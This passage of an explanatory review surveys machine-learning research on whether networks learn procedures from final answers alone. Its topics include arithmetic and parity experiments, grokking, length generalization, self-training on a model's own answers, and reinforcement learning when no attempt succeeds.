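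This result shows that a Transformer can learn multiplication from answers alone. Satariyan and colleagues used about twelve times as many examples as Bai and colleagues and included more problems with many carries, but their network without spaces had the same advantages and still failed. The successful network again learned the middle digits last, so the difficulty had not gone away. Written steps still worked better, as the same network reached 100 per cent accuracy within 13,000 training updates when it could write out its working.

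### Steps that did not help

In all these experiments, researchers could prove that a network had the capacity only by training it successfully. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *ALTA* with a programming language and a compiler that turns a program directly into a Transformer's parameters. If the compiled network works, the architecture can represent the procedure, regardless of what training would have produced. They could also run a program on the training inputs, record its variables at every layer and train a network to reproduce this record, called an execution trace.

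Three hand-written programs compute parity, this time of the whole string, so no positions are hidden. Two of them move along the string and update a running result. One locates each neighbour by relative position ("one to the left"), the other by numbered position ("position 14"). The third program counts all the ones, then looks up whether the count is odd. The networks compiled from these programs were all perfect. The trained networks saw strings of up to 20 bits, and the test included strings of up to 40. Guessing gives about 50 per cent.

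| Training signal | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces, numbered positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces, counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Answers only, best of eight variants | 100% | 65% | 52% |

The traces failed where they left part of the program unused. No training string had a position 25, so the data did not determine how the network should treat one. The counting traces never included the rule that 23 is odd. Shaw and colleagues predicted these failures by deleting the parts of each program that the training strings did not use and running the rest. Even a complete and correct record of the steps teaches only the parts of a procedure that the examples use.

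The comparison with answers only is less controlled than in the multiplication experiment, because the trace-trained networks had compiled attention heads and learned only their remaining parameters, while the networks trained on answers had to learn everything. The networks trained on answers behaved much like the counting program, although that program needs 31 rules for this training set and the one with relative positions needs seven. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favoured the program that takes the fewest layers to run.

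Showing the steps can make results worse. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained networks on classic algorithms such as sorting and finding shortest paths, with up to 16 items in training and 64 in the test. Their improved networks, trained only on inputs and outputs, scored higher on 14 of 18 tasks than standard networks trained to follow the steps. On heapsort, a sorting method, even the older type of answers-only network scored 69 out of 100, while the network trained to imitate the steps scored 32.

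The paper's explanation is that textbook algorithms handle items one at a time, while these networks can process many at once. On a sorting task, the network trained only on answers worked out almost the whole order in its first few steps. A network that has to imitate a sequential method cannot process items in parallel like this.

Training with steps was sometimes better. A more refined form of step supervision scored 72 on finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points, compared with 42 for the improved answers-only network. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's best sorting result beat the best step-supervised method, 98.7 to 95.2, but it needed an extra training signal that rewarded the network for treating two lists alike if their items had the same relative order. This signal contains no steps, but it draws on a person's knowledge of how sorting works.

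### Hidden steps trained by the answer alone

A network might also develop its own intermediate steps if it were given extra computation before answering. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on school math word problems. Before answering, the model produced a series of hidden states, lists of numbers that it fed back into itself instead of writing text. The training signal depended only on the final answer.

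The model solved 18.3 per cent of the problems. A version without any intermediate steps solved 18.7 per cent, so the extra computation brought no benefit. A version that learned from written solutions and wrote out its own steps solved 43.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues measured the gradients and found that the signal from the answer was concentrated on the first hidden state and faded over the later ones, which therefore got little guidance on what to compute.

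They then replaced the written steps with hidden states one at a time, while still training the model to predict the remaining written steps. This method, which resembles the disappearing steps in the multiplication experiment, raised the score to 31.2 per cent. Adding a network that had to reconstruct each written step from the hidden states raised it to 39.1 per cent.

The results depended heavily on the details of training. The reconstruction task brought no improvement when Chen and colleagues used it without the gradual replacement. Pulling each hidden state towards an average of the words in the matching step reduced the score from 31.2 to 23.2 per cent. Even failing to reset the training algorithm's internal memory between stages lowered it by 6.5 percentage points. The failure of answers-only training here may therefore also reflect this particular method more than hidden steps in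 general. Chen and colleagues caution that they tested only a small model on a narrow kind of task.

### A failure that later methods removed

Researchers were making such comparisons before Transformers existed. In *Knowledge Matters* (2016, first released in 2013), Gülçehre and Bengio wanted to test the idea that people learn abstract concepts largely because other people guide them. They gave a network small black-and-white images of three shapes, each made of five squares. The network had to decide whether all three shapes were the same, regardless of rotation and size.

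Standard methods of the time, including support vector machines, decision trees and ordinary neural networks, mostly did no better than guessing. Gülçehre and Bengio built a two-part network. The lower part examined each small patch of the image, and the upper part combined the results. In one version, they gave the lower part hints by training it to name the shape in each patch. With 40,000 training images, this version had an error rate of 3.1 per cent, against 36.0 per cent for the same architecture without hints. With 80,000 images, the rates were 0.01 and 12.4 per cent.

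The network needed hints only at the start of training. After one pass through the data with hints, it still got 39 per cent of the test images wrong. It was then trained on final answers alone, and its error fell to zero within 18 more passes. The hints had moved its parameters to a starting point from which it could learn the task without them.

But the hints were not necessary. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task from final answers with an ordinary network that had 98.5 per cent fewer parameters than the large one Gülçehre and Bengio had used. They relied on general training improvements that had become common since 2013, such as better starting parameters and a method that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. They also rebuilt the original network, which made progress without hints after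 more than a thousand passes through the data. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports success on a two-shape version of the task, where networks needed fewer training shapes when training changed their internal features more.

Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task, in which a network had to decide whether eight symbols in an image formed four matching pairs. No run of a standard network exceeded 92 per cent accuracy after 100 million examples. A network that they designed to count the symbols of each type across the whole image reached 100 per cent when trained on answers alone. Its architecture provided some of the guidance that would otherwise have come from the training data.

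### From small networks to large pretrained models

In the small experiments, adding a space between digits, changing the optimisation method or making a thousand more passes through the data could be enough for a network to learn from answers alone after it had failed to. One failed training run on a large model is therefore weak evidence about what another run would achieve.

The size of the gap does not transfer to large models. Bai and colleagues started from random parameters to exclude anything a model might already know about arithmetic from pretraining. A pretrained model may also multiply differently. Satariyan and colleagues cite studies that found pretrained models using collections of rough rules instead of carrying. They suggest that the models' training data never required them to learn a systematic method.

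The ban on written steps is another difference, because a large model that cannot multiply four-digit numbers without them can usually write out its working or run a program. Like the theorems, these experiments do not show whether written instructions would have helped, since none of the small networks could read them.

The small networks start from random parameters and have no skill at multiplication, so any skill they end up with came from the training. This gives them one advantage over large models, where a skill that appears after training may have been latent.

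## Grokking and length generalization: when a test score misses or overstates a learned procedure

The experiments so far scored each network on unseen examples when training stopped. That score can be too low, because some networks memorize their training examples first and learn the general procedure much later. It can also be too high, because a network may solve every new problem of a familiar length but fail on slightly longer ones.

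### Memorizing first

Researchers call the late, sudden arrival of a general rule "grokking". In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a Transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, on which 0 follows 96. Dividing 3 by 5 means finding the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. The answer is 20, because 5 × 20 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems, and the training data included the answers to half of them. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it didn't show that 20 comes after 19.

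Within 1,000 updates, the network got nearly all the training problems right. Its accuracy on the held-out half stayed close to chance, about 1 per cent, until roughly 100,000 updates. It then rose to nearly perfect by about a million. Anyone who had stopped at 50,000 updates would have concluded that the network had memorized the training answers and learned nothing about division.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When they trained the network on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each one-point reduction in that share raised the median time to reach 99 per cent accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, a training set five points smaller takes five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo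 97, the network did not generalize within 100,000 updates even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. But the division run had barely begun to improve after that many updates, so the network might still have generalized with longer training.

### Progress during the flat stretch

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues investigated whether anything changes inside a network while its test score stays flat. They trained a one-layer Transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113, then worked out from its parameters how it computed the answers.

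The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On the simplest version of its method, 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. Together they make 150/113, which is one full turn plus 37/113, and 37 is the right answer. The network combines the angles with a formula familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network does this on five circles at once, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. It then scores every possible answer by how closely the answer's angle matches the sum on each circle, and only the right answer matches exactly on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance, and when they instead removed everything else, its error fell by 70 per cent.

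Once they knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well the network did on all the problems when they kept only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training problems when they removed them. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training answers and did not use the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the algorithm gradually formed, but the error on both training and unseen problems hardly changed, so the test score did not reveal it. The test error dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorized answers disappeared from the parameters.

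The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. A tester whose network is still failing therefore has no finished algorithm to look for. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

Networks that learn parities, the hidden-position problems described earlier, also go through long stretches without visible improvement. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four positions among 10 to 30 bits. For most of them, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The results suggest that the networks were not just searching at random until they got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and in a million training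 runs none did. Runs that started from the same parameters also took about the same time, even when they saw different examples.

The gradient contains a weak signal from the start when only a few positions matter. Barak and colleagues analyse a single artificial neuron whose parameters all start at 1. With 51 input bits, their formula shows that the gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant positions by about one-thousandth if four positions matter, and by about one-millionth if ten do. Training amplifies this difference with each update, but the error barely changes until the relevant parameters are large enough. The parameters' distance from their starting values grew steadily during the flat stretch, in a pattern that differed from training on pure noise. Unlike the measures for modular addition, this distance can be tracked without knowing the solution in advance, although Barak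 and colleagues tried it only on parities.

### Why the general rule comes late

The usual explanation involves weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. A network can memorize quickly by adjusting to each example separately, but storing thousands of answers this way takes large parameters. The general rule takes longer to form. Once complete, it gives the same answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually removes the memorized answers.

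Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a network that has already found the general rule should lose it when training continues on a much smaller set, because memorizing a few examples requires only small parameters. They then observed this effect, called ungrokking, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also attribute the delay to the size of the parameters. They used this idea to produce grokking in networks for images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

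But small parameters cannot be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure, whereas the million-update division run had no weight decay. One possible reason is that Power and colleagues normally used small random batches, whose noise can help a network generalize, while Nanda and colleagues used every training example at each update. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) also cites cases of grokking in which the parameters were growing. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) offers a different account, with a proof for one-layer Transformers. It argues that generalizing requires attention to settle on the informative parts of the input, but once the rest of the network has memorized the answers, little error remains to guide attention there. As this account predicts, an intervention on attention could speed up grokking or prevent it.

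### Starting with parts of another network

If the network spends the delay finding a useful representation of its inputs, supplying that representation should shorten the delay. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this on addition modulo 113 in *Let Me Grok for You*. A network that received each number as a set of sines and cosines learned the general rule as fast as it learned the training examples. A network that received arbitrary symbols showed the usual delay. So did one that received representations from an OpenAI text-embedding model trained on ordinary text, so general knowledge of numbers was not enough. The representation had to suit the task. Binary digits, for example, removed the sharp jump for addition but not for multiplication.

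Usually nobody knows the right representation in advance, so Xu and colleagues took one from a weaker network. They trained a three-layer network until it solved 30 per cent of unseen additions, then used its representations of the numbers to initialize an eight-layer Transformer. This almost eliminated the delay. Training both networks took about 74 seconds of computing, compared with 393 seconds for training the Transformer from scratch. Representations taken before the weaker network began to generalize were much less useful.

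Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, copied more parts, and took them from a network that had learned a related task. Jia used the parameters of a one-layer network that could already compute a + b modulo 113 as the starting point for one that had to learn 2a + b. All 12 runs reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, after an average of 1,058 updates. When training started from scratch, only 2 of 12 runs did so within 30,000 updates. The other ten had the same architecture and training data as the successful runs, so they failed because of their starting parameters.

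Jia also found that success could be temporary. As training continued, accuracy in one set of one-layer runs dropped by up to 22 percentage points on average before recovering to 99.8 per cent. In two-layer networks, it fell from 98 to 19 per cent. A test during one of these drops would have missed a skill that the network had shown shortly before.

### Delayed learning in large-scale pretraining

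Small networks see the same few thousand examples repeatedly, whereas a language model reads most of its pretraining text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed learning in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorized from the checkpoint where the model began to predict it well, provided it continued to do so. They also lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

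Test scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a large amount of text. Mathematics and programming required many more memorized passages than the other two subjects. Scores did not rise in a single jump, because the model memorized different groups of text at different times, and the groups it memorized later also took longer to affect scores.

OLMoE sends each token through a small number of its many sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues found that the routes different passages took through the experts became more alike after the model's predictions of a passage had stopped improving, and that this change tracked the test scores. It is another sign of hidden progress, and researchers can measure it without knowing the final algorithm.

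This evidence is weaker than that from small networks. Ten stages give only rough timing, and the analysis concentrates on questions that the model eventually answered correctly. "Memorized" also means less here, because a model can predict a passage well if the passage resembles others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, separated seen from unseen material more carefully. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and identified the short phrase in each that the difference depends on. Only some of these phrases had appeared in a given stretch of the pretraining text. For all five grammatical phenomena they studied, the model mastered the unseen phrases later than the seen ones. So delayed generalization seems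 to occur in pretraining, though neither study found a delay close to the thousandfold one in the division experiment.

### When a fine-tuning test stops too early

A tester may fine-tune a model briefly on a task, see no improvement on unseen problems and report that the model cannot learn it. The grokking experiments show that this conclusion may be wrong, because improvement on unseen problems can come much later in training. The risk is greatest with small training sets, which are the easiest to collect and produce the longest delays.

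*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on when training stops. Gray trained a small Transformer to predict rows of binary cells, in which each cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the outcome of one. The network could work it out only because a wrong guess led to errors in later rows. Its accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until its accuracy on the others passed about 85 per cent, then rose sharply. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. When Gray extended training to 220 passes for patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

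Gray also describes a case where more training could not have helped. If the network predicts only one row ahead, a wrong guess about the hidden pattern has no visible consequences, so the training data contain no information about the pattern.

Training a network for longer does not always make it generalize, even when the information it needs is available. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports one run of 1.5 million updates on simple arithmetic. The network solved about 98 per cent of ordinary additions and subtractions, but none of the held-out problems.

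A tester cannot tell from the score alone whether a run is about to improve or never will. Besides waiting, the tester can add training examples, try several random starting points or strengthen the weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that penalizing large parameters more strongly reliably shortens the delay before the score improves, and that amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient has shortened it more than fiftyfold. If the model still fails, reporting how many updates and examples it received is more accurate than saying it could not learn.

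### Addition beyond the trained length

A perfect test score can also overstate what a network has learned. Suppose a network has learned to add numbers of up to three digits and gets every sum right, including 381 + 619 = 1000. It may still fail completely on 2381 + 4619, though a pupil who can add three-digit numbers needs no new method to get 7000.

One cause is how the network locates digits. In 381 + 619, the 3 must be added to the 6, four places to its right. In 2381 + 4619, the 2 must be added to the 4, five places to its right, so a network that has learned "four places to the right" finds the plus sign. Training on many lengths does not solve this, because the network can learn a separate distance for each length and still have none for the next length. The parity networks of Shaw and colleagues that relied on numbered positions failed for a similar reason.

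Writing the answer from left to right makes the task harder. The first digit of 1000 depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through every other column, so the network has to work out the whole chain before it writes anything. If it started with the units, each step would need only the digits in one column and the carry from the previous one.

Most random sums have no long carry chains, so the network can use a shortcut. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. A network that checked for carries only in the three columns to the right of each digit would therefore get more than 99 per cent of random ten-digit sums correct. It would fail on many sums in which a carry travels further, and such sums become more common as the numbers get longer.

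In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ordinary addition until the networks had essentially mastered problems of the trained lengths. On problems just five tokens longer, the networks did no better than chance.

Changing the format made a large difference. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit to mark its column and had the network write the units first. In this format, 54 + 37 becomes "a5 b4 + a3 b7", and the answer, 91, becomes "b1 a9". The network can match letters instead of counting places. Most networks trained this way on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry had to pass through every column. With the letters but the usual digit order, networks could add longer random numbers but failed on the longest carries. They succeeded on these too when the training set contained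 more sums with long carries.

A high score on problems like those in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the general procedure. Stronger evidence requires testing it on longer problems and on cases chosen so that likely shortcuts fail. A low score on longer problems is also hard to interpret, because the same kind of network may succeed when the digits are arranged differently. The letters help the network by showing which digits belong together. It is hard to say whether a network that needs them "can add", for the same reason that it is hard to say whether a model can do long division when the prompt explains how.

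### Procedures with short programs

Zhou and colleagues also propose two conditions under which a Transformer is likely to extend a procedure to longer inputs. A short program written in the Transformer's own operations must carry out the procedure at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only at the trained lengths.

To make this precise, they defined a small programming language called RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a Transformer. It has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

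A short program can copy a list without repeated items. To copy "a c d b", the network searches the original list for the item it just wrote, then writes the next one. This works at any length. In "a b a b a", the same item occurs several times, so the network has to keep track of its exact place. Networks extended their copying to longer lists only when no items repeated.

The proposal fitted the other tasks too. Networks generalized to longer inputs on counting, sorting and finding the most frequent item, which all have short programs, but not on ordinary addition or parity, for which Zhou and colleagues could find no short program. When a network could write down the running parity, most runs succeeded on 50-bit inputs after training on slightly more than 35 bits. Written steps helped only if they were easy to produce. On the most-frequent-item task, one natural-looking way of writing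 out the working made the results worse.

Variety in the length of the training sequences also mattered. Networks that learned to count in sequences of up to 50 numbers could continue almost perfectly to 100, but networks trained on sequences that were all the same length could not extend at all.

Zhou and colleagues present the proposal as a predictive rule and do not claim that trained networks contain these programs. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program must be easy to learn, since a large network with random starting parameters mixes many computations together. It is also unclear whether "short" should mean few rules or few layers, because the parity programs of Shaw and colleagues ranked differently on the two measures.

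### Training on self-made longer problems

Besides changing the format, researchers can also help a network handle longer problems by training it on its own answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-million-parameter Transformer on two million correct additions of up to 16 digits, written with the units first. The network then answered 50,000 problems with 17 digits, and they used its answers as training examples for the next round without checking whether they were right. They repeated this with 18 digits, and so on. The network eventually added 100-digit numbers with near-perfect accuracy.

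The method relies on the network solving many slightly longer problems correctly before it has trained on them. On harder tasks, too many of its answers were wrong, and training on these errors produced more errors in the next round until performance collapsed. Lee and colleagues prevented this by filtering the answers without checking them against the correct ones. One filter removed answers that were much shorter than others in the same batch, because the networks often left out digits or steps. For the other, they trained several networks from different random starts and kept only the answers that most of them agreed on. On multiplication of numbers of five and six digits, single networks were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of five networks were right 93 per cent of the time.

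| Task | Longest problems with correct answers supplied | Longest problems reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | More than 120 digits | None |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | About 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and agreement |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

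These networks had human help, although they did not need correct answers to longer problems. The researchers decided which problems were harder and how quickly to introduce them. Multiplication failed when both numbers grew by a digit at once, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. The first filter relied on the researchers knowing that harder problems have longer answers, and the multiplication examples showed every step.

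Other researchers have changed the network itself. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, which removes the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers. The paper reports better results on longer inputs than the baseline methods. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) continues this approach, training networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and testing them on up to 60. It describes ordinary Transformers as still struggling to extend addition to longer inputs without position hints. Wei's multiplication network also applied one learned step repeatedly, but it had step supervision.

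Lee and colleagues found that pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters improved faster and reached longer problems than networks trained from scratch. But a model can learn from its own answers only if some are right. If every attempt at the next length failed, filtering would leave no correct answers to train on.

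## Reinforcement learning on language models when no attempt succeeds

Like training on self-made answers, RL gives a model that never succeeds nothing to learn from. In a common form of RL, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each question, and a checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the successful attempt gets +15/16 and each of the others gets −1/16. If all sixteen fail, every attempt gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all sixteen succeed.

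*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) measured how common such empty groups can be. A two-billion-parameter model that reads images and text was right in 3.6 per cent of its attempts at 20,830 visual math problems. With four attempts per problem, between 85 and 97 per cent of groups contained no right answer at the start of training. Ordinary RL, which needs some right answers to learn from, still raised accuracy on similar unseen problems from near zero to 41 per cent.

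### How long a model waits for its first success

Suppose a solution takes ten decisions, and the model has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. On average, it gets all ten right once in 10 billion attempts. If training supplies the first eight decisions, the model has to get only two right, so it succeeds once in 100 attempts. The table shows the average wait for a success at 768 attempts per training step, the number *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used in an experiment described below.

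| Decisions supplied | Success rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 13 million steps |
| Two | 1 in 100 million | 130,000 steps |
| Four | 1 in a million | 1,300 steps |
| Six | 1 in 10,000 | 13 steps |
| Eight | 1 in 100 | None (about eight successes per step) |

If each step took a minute, 13 million steps would take nearly 25 years. A better starting model would succeed much sooner. One that made each decision correctly half the time would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. The same RL method can therefore work on one model and fail completely on another that is only moderately worse at each decision.

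A pass@128 of zero puts an upper limit on a model's success rate but does not prove that the rate is zero, though researchers often take it to mean that the skill is beyond the model's reach. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a pass@128 of zero means that all 128 attempts failed on every problem. A model that succeeds with probability p fails 128 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^128, which is about 5 per cent when p is 2.3 per cent. For a single problem, 128 failures therefore rule out only rates above roughly 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Failing all 12,800 attempts across 100 problems puts the average rate below about 1 in 4,300. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts could easily fail all 12,800, yet in training with 768 attempts per step it would succeed about once every 13 steps.

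### Learning to search a star graph

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a task on which the model never succeeded. The task uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central node. The model receives a list of connections between numbered nodes and has to give the route from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten paths of ten nodes each. The model can search in its chain of thought by following one path to its end and, if this is the wrong endpoint, going back to try another. The task requires almost no outside knowledge, so missing facts cannot explain a failure.

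The experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and four RL methods. One was a variant of GRPO that rewarded the model only for whether its answer was right. The other three were designed to learn more from rare rewards. VinePPO scores each intermediate step by how much it changes the success rate of new attempts continued from that point. Rewarding Progress does the same, but a different model writes the continuations. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which encourages varied attempts.

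All four methods worked on graphs with three paths of three nodes, where the model was right about 20 per cent of the time before training, but they finished with a success rate of zero on the hard graphs. There, VinePPO's continuations all failed too, so no step scored better than another. For Rewarding Progress, Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helper models that solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs. The helpers' step scores looked useful at least half the time, but the model in training often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model.

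Then they went back to the plain method and changed only the data. When half of the training examples were easier graphs, with five paths of five nodes, the model learned to solve about 85 per cent of the hard graphs. A model trained only on the easier graphs still solved about 65 per cent of the hard ones.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, the model learned to explore two paths and then answer, which is not enough when there are ten paths. On graphs with five paths of two nodes, it could look up the endpoint in the list of connections, so it never learned to go back and try again. In both cases the training score levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy examples, which were half of the total. Mixing all three easy types with the hard graphs worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easy problems will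 help.

The study covers one model and one task, and most runs stopped after 1,000 updates or 24 hours. Prakash and Buvanesh also wrote their own versions of several methods because no official code was available, so those methods might perform better with better implementations. The successful run doesn't depend on those implementations. In that run, the model learned to search using only feedback on whether its answers were right, without seeing a worked solution, although the same algorithm had failed when every example was hard.

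### Partial credit on an invented puzzle

A more detailed score can also get learning started. Sun and colleagues created DELTA, a set of programming tasks, some based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A program can remove a colour from the front of a robot's tape, add one to the end, and route the robot according to the colours it finds. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

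Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, had a pass@128 of zero on this family of problems. RL that rewarded only programs that passed every test case made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 completely correct. They continued training from there with the original pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, and then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

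Sun and colleagues call this grokking because it resembles the late jumps in small supervised networks. The cause may differ, since they attribute the delay mainly to the scarcity of successful attempts. When they saved successful programs and reused them in training, the jump came earlier, although the model took longer to reach its final level.

The first failed run shows only that the model did not learn the skill from pass/fail rewards, starting from its original parameters, in that number of steps. The same pass/fail rewards worked after the period of partial credit. This was still outcome supervision, because the tests graded only finished programs, not the reasoning behind them, and the model never saw a correct program that someone else had written. However, partial credit gives the model more information than a pass/fail verdict, and somebody has to write test cases that reward useful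 progress.

Partial credit did not always help. On a harder Manufactoria family, the partial score rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried easier puzzles in place of partial credit, and the choice of puzzle mattered as much as it had with the star graphs. Puzzles that involved recognising repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, but puzzles of about the same difficulty that involved reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

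### Proofs that easy examples help

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that whether RL works in a reasonable time can depend on easy examples. In the paper's task, the input describes two separate chains of n nodes and names a starting node on one of them. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of 1 if that is the chain it started on. Before training, the model has only a weak tendency to move forward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

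In this task, learning can stall even though the model often receives rewards. A model that wanders between the chains still finishes at the right end about half the time, but if it started far away, its success is mostly luck and is weak evidence of which steps were good. Suppose the model moves straight ahead except that each step has a 10 per cent chance of a jump that leaves it with an even chance of finishing at the right end. From two steps away, 81 per cent of attempts reach the end without such a jump. From 50 steps away, about 0.5 per cent do, and from 200 steps away, fewer than one in a billion.

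The theorems show that, for a chain of length n, if a share c of the training examples start within some fixed number of steps of the end, the training time needed for every step to go forward with probability at least 1 − ε grows no faster than n²/(cε²). The trained model also succeeds from starting points much further from the end. But if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time is exponential in n.

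The proof covers a simplified one-layer Transformer with exact gradients, and the positive result excludes training examples of medium difficulty. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that learning still worked without most of these restrictions. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding it for the final answer and the correct format. After training only on problems of difficulty level 15, it solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 per cent, and training on levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6 per cent. Training only on very simple problems did not prepare it for the hard ones. The effect is large, but the model trained only on hard problems still solved about half of them, which is far from the complete failure in the theorem.

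*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result about curricula, which are sequences of training problems that start with easier cases. Suppose a curriculum divides a skill into L stages, and each stage takes about C attempts to learn once the model has mastered the previous ones. The whole curriculum then takes about L × C attempts, whereas learning the final task directly takes about C^L. With ten stages of ten attempts each, that is 100 attempts instead of 10 billion.

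Bu and colleagues proved that this kind of saving is possible for Transformers when the pretrained model gives similar probabilities to the possible next steps. Their result covers curricula in which the problems gradually get longer or the hints gradually get shorter. The saving disappears if one stage is almost as hard as the whole task. This may be why practice with binary numbers failed to prepare the DELTA model for the target puzzles.

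### Revealing part of a solution and then withdrawing it

If worked solutions are available, a developer can make a curriculum from them. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaBack, a method that puts the beginning of a solution in the prompt and uses RL to train the model to finish it. AdaBack adjusts the amount shown for each problem separately, hiding more of the solution when the model's attempts score well and revealing more when they score badly. The model learns the last steps first and eventually has to produce the whole solution.

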